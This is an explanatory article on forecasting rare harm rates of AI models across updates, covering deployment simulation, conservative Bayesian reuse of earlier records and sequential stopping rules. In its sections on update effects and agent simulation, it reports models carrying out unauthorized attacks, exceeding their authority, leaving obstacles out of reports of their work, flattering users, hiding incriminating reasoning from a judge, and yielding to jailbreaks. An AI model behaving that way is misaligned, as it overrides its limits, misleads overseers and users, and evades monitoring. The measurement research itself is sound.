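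Rare harms are hard to predict even when the system doesn't change. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000 replies, or about two flagged replies if the simulation used some 200,000 conversations. The 95% interval around that rate runs from about 0.1 to 3.6, and the real rate was 4.6. OpenAI says it does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

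### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would count as harassment. It called the method "still experimental" and said the rate in real use should be lower because the estimate leaves out safeguards other than the model's own training. The estimate is therefore a rate for one version of the model, not for the whole service.

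Nobody has published a fair check of that forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says the simulation had changed so much since April that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the earlier estimates. The new forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, was 0.0086%, less than a sixth of the earlier figure for GPT-5.5. But the card reports no significant difference between the two models in this category when both were simulated in the same way, so most of the apparent fall must come from changes in the method or the traffic.

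Simulating both models has an advantage over comparing the candidate's simulated rate with the old model's real one, because an error that affects both simulated rates equally cancels in their ratio. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found only two statistically significant changes in forbidden or harmful content. The rate of sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and that of bad replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The significance test would wrongly flag up to one in ten unchanged categories, and OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories at once. One of the two changes could therefore easily be due to chance.

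The simulation seems to have become more realistic. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the results with real use, the median error was a factor of 1.2. OpenAI can run this check before every release because it needs only the current model, but it would not detect a fault that affects only the candidate model.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent's past tasks are harder to replay than a chatbot's text conversations, because the agent may call hundreds of tools in one turn and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex.

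The second model works better with more information. The researchers gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of the extra information. When the second model had all of it, that rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

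That is a good result, but the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this same kind of test, and a more capable model might notice more. The original session is also less helpful when the candidate departs from the old model's approach, which is when new kinds of harm seem most likely.

Test recognition is less of a concern in ordinary chat, where GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. A commenter on the forum post by Williams and colleagues points out that tool errors and unexpected file changes make models suspect a test in real use too. A simulation that left out such problems could therefore arouse less suspicion but be less realistic.

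When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own past Codex tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use. This supports using simulated tools, but it does not test whether the method can predict a new version's rates. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories, and that nearly all of the misbehaviour would be minor. The rate at the second-highest of the judge's severity levels was 0.01% for both models.

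OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the judge relied on that reasoning, as it did for deceptive behaviour in the GPT-5 studies, some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that the judge no longer detected.

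### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders cannot repeat these studies, because only OpenAI has its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 requests from WildChat.

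Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So conversations about two years old, with much weaker models, still contained some information about current harm rates.

WildChat conversations predict agents' behaviour less well. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models on eight categories of misalignment and found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely related to agents than in the other two. They also report an average error of only a factor of 3.6 across all eight, so the two figures must use different kinds of average. The safest conclusion is that the forecasts were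 much worse for agent-like behaviour. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

A public collection also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat requests and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, and their ranking on WildChat agreed almost perfectly with their ranking on Petri. Sheahan and Carroll concede that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

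An outside researcher can use WildChat to make a forecast but needs the developer's private data to check it. In every comparison with real use described here, OpenAI's researchers chose the categories, ran the judges and calculated the errors. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 92% figure and adds no independent test. Registering the GPT-5.4 forecasts was a partial safeguard, because it let readers see that the first hypothesis had failed and that the team had changed its forecasts after the release.

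## How far an old version's record counts for the new one

Deployment simulation takes conversations from the old version but counts only the new version's replies. But a developer may have had time to judge only 5,000 of Version 2's replies, or may worry about a harm too rare to appear in any test of practical size. It then has a reason to use Version 1's record as well, and has to decide how much that record should count.

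### Reusing, discarding or discounting the record

Some regulators count almost all of an old version's good record toward the new one. In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can use a simplified approval process by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as it was before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that practitioners in many industries rely on the belief that a new system is no worse than the old one, but that nobody seemed to have worked out mathematically what this belief implies.

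The opposite policy is to discard the record after any change. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use were identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, find this too strict. They accept that a small change can make a system much less reliable, but say this is rare, so they treat the old record as only slightly less relevant evidence.

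Discounting falls between these policies, and its simplest form counts each old reply as a fraction of a new one. The table applies three weights to the invented example, in which Version 1 gave 30 harmful replies in 100,000 and Version 2 gave none in 5,000.

| Weight of a Version 1 reply | Harmful replies counted | Replies counted | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discard) | 0 | 5,000 | 0% | 0.060% |
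| 0.1 | 3 | 15,000 | 0.020% | 0.052% |
| 1 (full reuse) | 30 | 105,000 | 0.029% | 0.039% |

Giving the old version's record more weight makes the estimate worse and the upper bound better. The right weight depends on what the update did, so it cannot be determined from the replies alone.

An assessor who has records from many earlier systems can estimate how much weight to give them. Nuclear engineers have used a two-stage model that treats the failure rates of old and new systems as draws from one unknown distribution, much as de Finetti treated coins that look similar but not identical. If past rates were close together, the old records count for a lot. Littlewood and colleagues object that the assessor must first fully specify their beliefs about that distribution and show that the systems are similar enough to share it. A single predecessor also provides almost no evidence of how widely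 the rates vary.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a complete prior, a degree of belief for every possible value of the harm rate. When testers have seen few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by using only the beliefs an assessor can defend, such as "I am 80% sure that the rate is below one in 1,000". Many complete priors fit that statement, and the calculation uses the one that gives the worst answer given the test results. Anyone whose beliefs fit the statement would therefore get an answer no worse than this from their own complete prior.

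Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that the worst prior for the expected failure rate differs from the worst prior for confidence that the rate is below a fixed limit. An assessor who uses one in place of the other will get an answer that is too optimistic.

Littlewood and colleagues applied the method to a system that replaces an older one. Their central belief is the no-worse-than assumption, which an assessor holds with confidence *c*:

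$$\Pr\,(r_2\le r_1)=c,$$

where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the failure rates of the old and new systems.

Suppose the assessor knows that the old rate is exactly *p* and has not yet tested the new system. With probability *c*, the new rate is at most *p*. Otherwise the assessor has said nothing about it, so in the worst case the new system fails every time. The expected new rate is therefore at most

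$$c\cdot p+(1-c)\cdot 1 = 1-c(1-p).$$

If Version 1's rate is 0.03% and the developer is 90% sure that Version 2 is no worse, the bound is 10.03%, nearly all of which comes from the 10% doubt. Halving Version 1's rate would lower the bound only to 10.01%, but raising the developer's confidence, *c*, to 99% would lower it to about 1.03%. To keep the bound at 0.06%, twice the old rate, the developer would have to be 99.97% sure. So if the new version hasn't been tested, a long record of the old one is of little use unless the doubt about the update is about as small as the harm rate.

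The bound of about one in ten is far higher than anyone expects Version 2's failure rate to be, because it allows for a chatbot that gives a harmful reply to every request. A developer who can defend a ceiling on how high the failure rate could be after an update should add it to the stated beliefs. With a ceiling of 1%, the bound becomes 0.9 × 0.03% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.13%, which is far lower but still more than four times the old rate.

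Uncertainty about the old rate makes the bound worse. If the assessor has a doubt *α* that the old rate is really below *p*, and *α* is smaller than *c*, the bound becomes

$$1-(c-\alpha)(1-p).$$

The two doubts add up because, in the worst case, they never overlap. If the developer is 97.5% sure that Version 1's rate is at most 0.043%, the top of its interval, and *c* is still 90%, the bound rises to about 12.5%.

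### What a short test of the new version adds

Even a few tests of the new version change this picture. Suppose again that the old rate is exactly *p*, and that the new version gives *n* harmless replies in a row. The worst prior now puts probability *c* on a new rate of exactly *p* and the rest on a single higher rate *z*. The bound on the expected rate is the largest value, over all *z* above *p*, of

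$$\frac{c\,p\,(1-p)^n+(1-c)\,z\,(1-z)^n}{c\,(1-p)^n+(1-c)\,(1-z)^n}.$$

The most damaging *z* is high enough to matter but low enough that the version can still pass the test. A single harmless reply is enough to rule out that a chatbot always fails.

With *p* at 0.03% and *c* at 90%, the bound falls from 10.03% to about 0.07% after 100 harmless replies, and to about 0.031% after 5,000. Without Version 1's record, 100 harmless replies would give a 95% upper bound of about 3%. Version 1's record and a short test of Version 2 are each weak evidence about Version 2, but together they are fairly strong, because the record makes a rate near 0.03% plausible and the test makes a much higher rate implausible.

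However, the bound never falls below 0.03%, no matter how many harmless replies Version 2 gives, because the developer said only that Version 2 is no worse than Version 1, and it could be exactly as bad. Littlewood and colleagues found the same kind of limit in their examples. They propose stating how likely it is that the old system was much better than *p*, or even free of faults. That can make sense for a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but not for Version 1, which has already given 30 harmful replies. Once Version 2 has a long record of its own, the developer should rely mainly on that.

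A developer may care less about the expected rate than about a limit, such as 0.06%. After *n* harmless replies, the confidence that Version 2 is within a limit *b* is at least

$$\frac{c\,(1-p)^n}{c\,(1-p)^n+(1-c)\,(1-b)^n}.$$

With *c* at 90%, about 2,500 harmless replies bring this confidence to 95%. The 3/*n* rule, which ignores Version 1, requires 5,000. With *c* at 50%, the developer would need about 9,800. The two approaches require the same number of replies when *c* is about 81%. The comparison is rough, because the 3/*n* rule limits how often a method would go wrong and doesn't measure degrees of belief. Still, it shows that a weak no-worse-than assumption doesn't reduce the testing needed. Littlewood and colleagues suggest a *c* of 50% as a cautious value for a bug fix when the assessor knows only that fixes help more often than they harm.

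### Why the old system's distribution is not a cautious prior

Littlewood and colleagues proved that using the distribution of belief about an old system's failure rate as the prior for a new system can be optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This choice of prior looks cautious because the full distribution comes from years of experience with the old system, and the new one can only be as good or better.

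For example, suppose the old system fails either 1% or 0.01% of the time, and the assessor thinks both equally likely. The table compares two new systems, neither of which can be worse than the old one. The first always has the same failure rate as the old system. The second fails 0.4% of the time if the old system's rate is 1%, and 0.01% of the time if the old system's rate is 0.01%.

| New system | Rate if the old rate is 1% | Rate if the old rate is 0.01% | Expected rate before testing | Expected rate after 300 clean tests |
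|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the old one | 1% | 0.01% | 0.51% | 0.06% |
| Better in the bad case | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.10% |

A system that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, so 300 passes nearly rule out that failure rate. A system that fails 0.4% of the time has a 30% chance of passing them all, so the same result leaves much more doubt, even though this system is better. An assessor who copies the old version's distribution assumes that a bad new system would fail often enough for the tests to expose it.

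The relative error from copying the old system's distribution grows with the amount of testing. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system has an expected failure rate of about 0.1%, and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. After 10,000 tests without a failure, copying the old distribution gives an expected rate of 0.008% for the new system, while the worst case is 0.014%. After 100,000 such tests, the rates are 0.0009% and 0.0026%, a factor of about three.

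### Miles driven before a change

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much difference the no-worse-than assumption makes for self-driving cars. In their example, a hypothetical manufacturer is 90% sure, before any road tests, that Version A of its car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. Version A must drive 69 million miles without a death for the manufacturer to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human. It does so, and the manufacturer then updates the car to Version B.

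If the manufacturer is certain that Version B is no worse than Version A, all of Version A's miles count in full and Version B needs no further testing. With 99% confidence, Version B has to drive about 19 million miles without a death. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, well over twice what Version A needed with no predecessor, because the manufacturer began with a 90% belief that Version A met a very demanding target, whereas Version B has only an uncertain link to Version A. A manufacturer that could defend the 90% belief for Version B directly would do better to rely on that instead.

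In this calculation, strangely, if Version A keeps driving without a death, the extra miles at first reduce the testing that Version B needs but eventually increase it. This happens because the worst prior includes the possibility that Version A is nearly flawless while Version B just misses the required standard. Each mile Version A drives without a death makes that possibility more likely relative to the others.

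Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a prior, since experience rarely supports it, but it is consistent with every belief the assessor stated. They advise treating an absurd worst case as a sign that the assessor may not have stated everything they know. The assessor might add, for example, that Version B is as likely to be an improvement when Version A is excellent as when it is mediocre. Partial forms of this belief reduce the effect in Salako and colleagues' calculations but do not remove it.

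A more recent example calculates how much old evidence counts relative to new evidence. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven through an autumn and winter without a failure and will now drive in spring and summer. They count driving scenarios instead of miles. In their invented figures, 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones involve dangerous conditions, and they take this as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80% confidence, in each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They want to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer.

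They find that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 clean summer ones, or roughly eight old scenarios for each new one. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence rises from 84.4% with no winter record to 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. A longer winter record would add little, because the gain levels off at a limit that depends on the stated beliefs.

That example involves the same car in a different season, which is like offering the same version of a language model to new users. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so their study gives no basis for applying the figure of eight to one to a retrained model. Comparing weather records gives some basis for judging whether summer roads are easier, but two sets of weights can't be compared as simply.

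Even an unchanged system can fail when its surroundings change. Littlewood and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies when an old system moves to a setting that seems no more demanding. They give the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance unit, which engineers reused in Ariane 5 because they mistakenly believed the new rocket would be no more demanding.

### How updates have changed harm rates

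How far the old version's record counts depends on *c*. Salako and colleagues would base *c* on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse, so a developer should look at the effects of past updates.

The ChatGPT figures in the first section cover three updates and five kinds of harm, which gives 15 changes, seven increases and eight decreases. Random variation alone would make about half of the measured rates rise even if no update had any effect, so this split does not mean that *c* is about one half. The larger changes are more informative. Seven rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and four of these rose. At least one of the five rates rose after each update. Changes in traffic, system prompts and routing may explain part of this, but the figures do not support a *c* of 90%.

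They also show that *c* depends on how much the developer claims. If an update has an independent 90% chance of being no worse on each of five kinds of harm, the chance that it is no worse on all five is only 59%.

Tests against deliberate attacks have given equally mixed results. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attacking model disguised each request in two ways, once by repeated search and once by a single try at persuasion, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. An attempt counted as successful if at least four of five AI judges rated the reply as harmful.

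| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, of 15,652 | 902 | 426 | 1,282 |
| Success rate | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate of search, among attempts that drew a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success rate of persuasion, among attempts that drew a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Attacks succeeded less than half as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, and three times as often against its successor, Fable 5.1, as against Fable 5. These differences are too large for the sample sizes to be due to chance, but the test conditions also differed. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and never tested Fable 5 with it, so he treats it as established that Fable 5.1 is easier to break than Fable 5, but not by how much. Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 is easier to break also depends on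 how many judges must count an attack as successful. If one or two are enough, Opus 4.8 is the easiest to break. Fable 5 was the hardest to break under every rule, partly because it often returned nothing.

The overall rates hide changes in both directions. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while the success rate of persuasion on requests about crime and fraud rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the rate on cybersecurity requests fell from 9.2% to 0.3%, yet Fable 5 was the worst of the three models on misinformation. These rates were measured under attack, not in ordinary use, but they are good evidence that a newer model can be worse on some kinds of harm.

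OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain in simulations. These findings are compatible because refusal rates measure how a model responds when a user asks for help with an attack, not whether it carries out attacks that nobody authorized. A developer with only the refusal figures would have concluded that the update made the model safer.

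OpenAI dropped the planned October 2026 release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. But it fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist. If such trade-offs are common, an update that fixes one fault will often worsen another.

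OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as thezvi quotes it, reports that both models became easier to jailbreak, or talk out of their safety training. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. Both were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The quoted passages give no rates, so they don't show how large these changes were.

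Some updates cause a kind of harm that the developer was not measuring. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of its release because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that its release tests had not tracked this behaviour. A developer could have been justifiably 99% confident about every harm it measured and still have released that update.

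A narrow update can also have broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. They called this emergent misalignment. The training data were deliberately flawed, so the result does not show how often ordinary updates go wrong. But it weakens the argument, which Salako and colleagues made about conventional systems, that a small change rarely causes a large loss of reliability.

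Other updates have greatly reduced unwanted replies, as OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 did on the company's mental-health test. Developers often aim an update at a known fault and often succeed, but it is harder to show that nothing else got worse.

### What could justify a high *c*

The evidence for a high *c* depends on the kind of change. Salako and colleagues describe a safety system to which engineers add an independent monitor that can trigger the safe action by itself. The new system then fails only in cases where the old one would have failed too, so the failure rate cannot rise unless the monitor itself causes trouble. Adding a filter that can only block a chatbot's replies is a similar change. If the weights, settings and requests stay the same, the filter can remove harmful replies but cannot add any. The main doubt is whether users will rephrase their requests when replies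 are blocked.

Retraining gives no such guarantee, because it can alter the reply to any request. The developer has to rely on the history of similar updates, and the closest count in the earlier sections comes from Hossain and colleagues' text classifiers. Those classifiers got worse in 16 of 81 comparisons, which suggests a *c* of about 80%. In the example with a limit of 0.06%, *c* would have to be slightly higher than that before Version 1's record saved any testing.

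The history must also distinguish between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that count the errors of a self-driving car's warning system without separating false alarms from missed dangers. It shows that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For a chatbot, a count of harmful outputs would stay the same if an update replaced 30 insults with 30 sets of instructions for making weapons.

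A developer can calculate how much history a given *c* requires, as Choi and colleagues did for training runs. To be 95% confident that at most one update in ten makes things worse, the developer needs 29 independent, similar updates in a row without one that makes things worse. For one in 100, it takes 299. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists two updates to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. At two a month, 29 updates would take more than a year, and 299 would take more than twelve years. Cursor, with a new version every five hours, could release 299 in about two months. Keeping the untested bound at 0.06% would require 99.97% confidence, which would take about 10,000 updates.

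The developer also has to check that each of those updates did no harm, which takes the most testing. The developer would have to judge roughly 200,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.03% to 0.045%. Building the history that justifies a high *c* therefore requires judging far more replies than the few thousand it would save on the next update.

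## When enough has been measured on one version

If the old version's results are weak evidence about the new version, the developer has to test the new version directly and decide when to stop. Fixing the number of replies in advance keeps the statistics simple, but it wastes effort when the answer is clear early. Many developers would rather check the results as they come in and stop when the answer looks settled, but the error rates of ordinary statistical tests don't hold under this approach.

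### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the developer wants to release Version 2 only if its harm rate is below 0.06%, and its true rate is exactly 0.06%. If none of the first 5,000 replies is harmful, the 95% upper bound is 0.06% and the developer wrongly approves the version. This happens about 5% of the time, which is the intended error rate. But if one reply is harmful, the developer can keep testing until about 7,900 replies, when one harmful reply gives the same upper bound. Two harmful replies give that bound at about 10,500 replies, and three at about 12,900. Each check would have a 5% error rate if it were the only one. A developer who stops at the first success approves the version at one of these four checks 10.8% of the time, and further checks would raise that figure.

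Checking results more often as data come in raises the chance of a false positive. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated comparisons between two groups of pupils who did not really differ, with a test at the 5% level after every 10 pupils per group. By 100 pupils per group, 19.5% of the simulated studies had found a difference, and by 1,000 pupils 37.6% had. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), on online experiments, notes that someone who tests after every observation and can continue forever will eventually get a false positive. Even one extra observation can raise the error rate. According to *One optional observation inflates α by 100/√n per cent* (2007), a researcher who has 100 observations and adds one more if the result is not significant raises a 5% error rate to about 5.4% in a standard test.

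*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) objects that the error rate depends on the claim. A researcher who reports only what one test found at one sample size can keep that test's 5% error rate, and the inflated rate applies to the broader claim that at least one test in the series succeeded. The distinction is correct, but it doesn't help a developer who releases the version as soon as any check succeeds, because that decision depends on the whole series.

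### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald, a statistician working on quality control, devised a test that allows a check after every observation. The developer chooses two rates, one good enough to accept and one bad enough to reject, and the error allowed in each direction. Take 1 in 10,000 as the good rate, 1 in 1,000 as the bad one, and 5% for each error. After *n* replies, *k* of them harmful, the developer calculates how many times more probable these results are at the good rate than at the bad one:

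$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{0.0001}{0.001}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.9999}{0.999}\right)^{n-k}.$$

The developer accepts the good rate if Λ reaches 19 (95% divided by 5%), accepts the bad rate if Λ falls to 1/19, and otherwise judges another reply. Each harmless reply raises Λ by 0.09%, so it takes about 3,270 replies to accept the good rate if none are harmful. Each harmful reply divides Λ by 10, which takes about 2,560 more harmless replies to offset.

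| Harmful replies so far | Accept the good rate after | Accept the bad rate if they all came within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,270 replies | never |
| 1 | 5,830 replies | never |
| 2 | 8,380 replies | 1,840 replies |
| 3 | 10,940 replies | 4,400 replies |

The repeated checks do not raise the chance of error, because Wald set the thresholds for the whole series. His test also needs fewer replies, about 4,000 on average if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, compared with about 6,300 for a fixed-size test with the same two rates and error probabilities. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) cites Wald's work to counter the common belief that repeated checks must make a sequential test less efficient.

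The guarantee covers only the two chosen rates and rates outside the range between them. Version 1's rate of 0.03% falls within that range, and this test would accept a version with that rate about 73% of the time. If the developer considers 0.03% too high, they have to set the bad rate at 0.03% or lower, and the test will take longer.

### Bounds that hold at any stopping time

Wald's test produces a decision, but a developer may also want an upper bound that anyone can read at any moment. A confidence sequence provides one. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a series of ranges, one after each observation, with a stated probability, such as 95%, that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only if the sample size was chosen beforehand.

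One way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the allowed error among all future looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the *n*th look a share of 6/(π²*n*²), which is 61% of the error for the first look and 15% for the second. The shares add up to 1 even if the looks never end. The resulting margin is too wide for rare harms, since it is still about 1.2 percentage points either way after 100,000 replies. A tighter formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces it to about 0.6 points, but would need about 39 million replies to reach 0.03 points. Both formulas allow for as much random variation as a rate of 50% would produce, which is far more than a rate of 0.03% produces.

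Confidence sequences based on betting avoid that waste. In this method, an imaginary gambler bets against the claim that the harm rate is at least *u*. Each harmless reply multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + *λu*, and each harmful one by 1 − *λ*(1 − *u*), where *λ* is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable to the gambler, who then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. The developer can therefore reject the claim whenever the money reaches 20 times the stake, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting it if it is true, however often anyone has checked the results.

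With *u* at 0.1% and *λ* at 0.9, about 3,330 harmless replies multiply the money by 20, and each harmful reply loses nine tenths of it. These figures nearly match Wald's because his Λ is almost the same bet. To get an upper bound, the developer runs this game for every value of *u* and takes the lowest rate rejected. After 5,000 replies, all harmless, the bound is about 0.067%. A sample size fixed in advance would give 0.060%, but the slightly higher bound lets the developer stop at any time.

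In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply this method to kinds of failure that nobody has yet seen. They bound the probability that the next session will contain one, since developers can fix or plan for the kinds they already know about. They mix bets of different sizes and starting times, because early sessions reveal many new kinds of failure and a bettor who started with the first session would lose everything.

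They tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had identified 538 kinds of failure. By drawing repeatedly from this fixed set, they could compare the bound with the true probability. The bound held throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of trials, against a target of 95%. It took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. A variant that used a cheap automatic labeller and checked only some of its labels needed 896 true labels to do the same, but 8,943 sessions.

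A 10% chance of a new kind of failure is not rare. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take at least 30,000 sessions, even if none of them contained a failure. The method also depends on the system staying unchanged, so that the chance of meeting something new can only fall as testing continues. Li and colleagues point out that if a failure probability could change arbitrarily between observations, past observations would give no information about the next one, and no valid stopping rule could exist. Their certificate therefore applies only to the version and inputs that the developer tested.

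Comparing models can take much less testing than certifying one. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used confidence sequences to identify the top three of 395 language models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far from the top and their testing could end early.

### Whether a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule

Some statisticians reject the whole concern about stopping. *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* (2020) quotes Ward Edwards and colleagues, who wrote in 1963 that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation". For a Bayesian, 30 harmful replies in 100,000 support the same beliefs about the rate whether the developer planned to stop at 100,000 replies or at the thirtieth harmful one. The probability of the data given each possible rate differs between the two plans only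 by a constant factor, so the same prior leads to the same conclusion.

The argument is sound for someone who trusts the prior. If new versions' harm rates really follow the prior, and the developer approves each version when its probability of being acceptable reaches 95%, at most 5% of approvals will be mistaken under any stopping rule. If the prior is too optimistic, the 5% limit no longer holds, and checking often gives a bad version more chances to pass. A regulator who does not share the developer's prior has good reason to ask for a confidence sequence.

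*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software for the UK's AI Security Institute that takes the Bayesian approach. The program stops testing when the interval around a score is narrow enough, by default when a 97% interval spans less than 5 percentage points. In nine trials of about 2,000 model runs each, it would have avoided 57% to 97% of the runs, and the scores from the shortened trials differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pilditch notes that a narrow interval can still be wrong. In one of his simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value with 94% probability did so only about 80% of the time.

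This kind of precision suits capability scores better than rare harms. When a success rate seems to be below 1%, Pilditch's program multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so the interval must span less than 1 point. With a uniform prior, about 350 harmless replies would be enough, but they would show only that the harm rate is probably below 1%, and 1% is more than 30 times Version 1's rate. A developer can set a much stricter limit, but must first know which rates matter.

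Stopping once the estimate stabilizes is even riskier, because an estimate of zero stays the same until the first failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that failure estimates became stable after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt and proposed stopping at that point. But a prompt with a 1% chance of drawing a harmful reply will, more often than not, produce no harmful replies in 50 samples.

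### How little a clean record proves

Rare harms require a large sample under any stopping rule. By the 3/*n* rule, bounding a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million replies, all harmless. A developer who can judge 100,000 replies a day needs 30 days. If a new version replaces the old one every two weeks, the developer can judge only 1.4 million replies per version, which gives an upper bound of about 2.1 in a million even if every reply is harmless.

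Engineers met this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft fail less than once in a billion hours. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude after a program has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failure. Under their way of representing ignorance, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* is

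$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

The observer should therefore give even odds that the program will run without failure for another period as long as the one already observed. Even odds on a billion hours would require watching for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, a chatbot that has given 3 million replies, none of them harmful, has a 75% chance of getting through the next million without a harmful one. If it answers a million requests a day, the chance of at least one harmful reply tomorrow is one in four.

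Strong prior evidence could make up for limited testing, but nearly all the confidence would have to come from that evidence. In one example, an assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. The assessor must have given the system essentially those odds before the test began.

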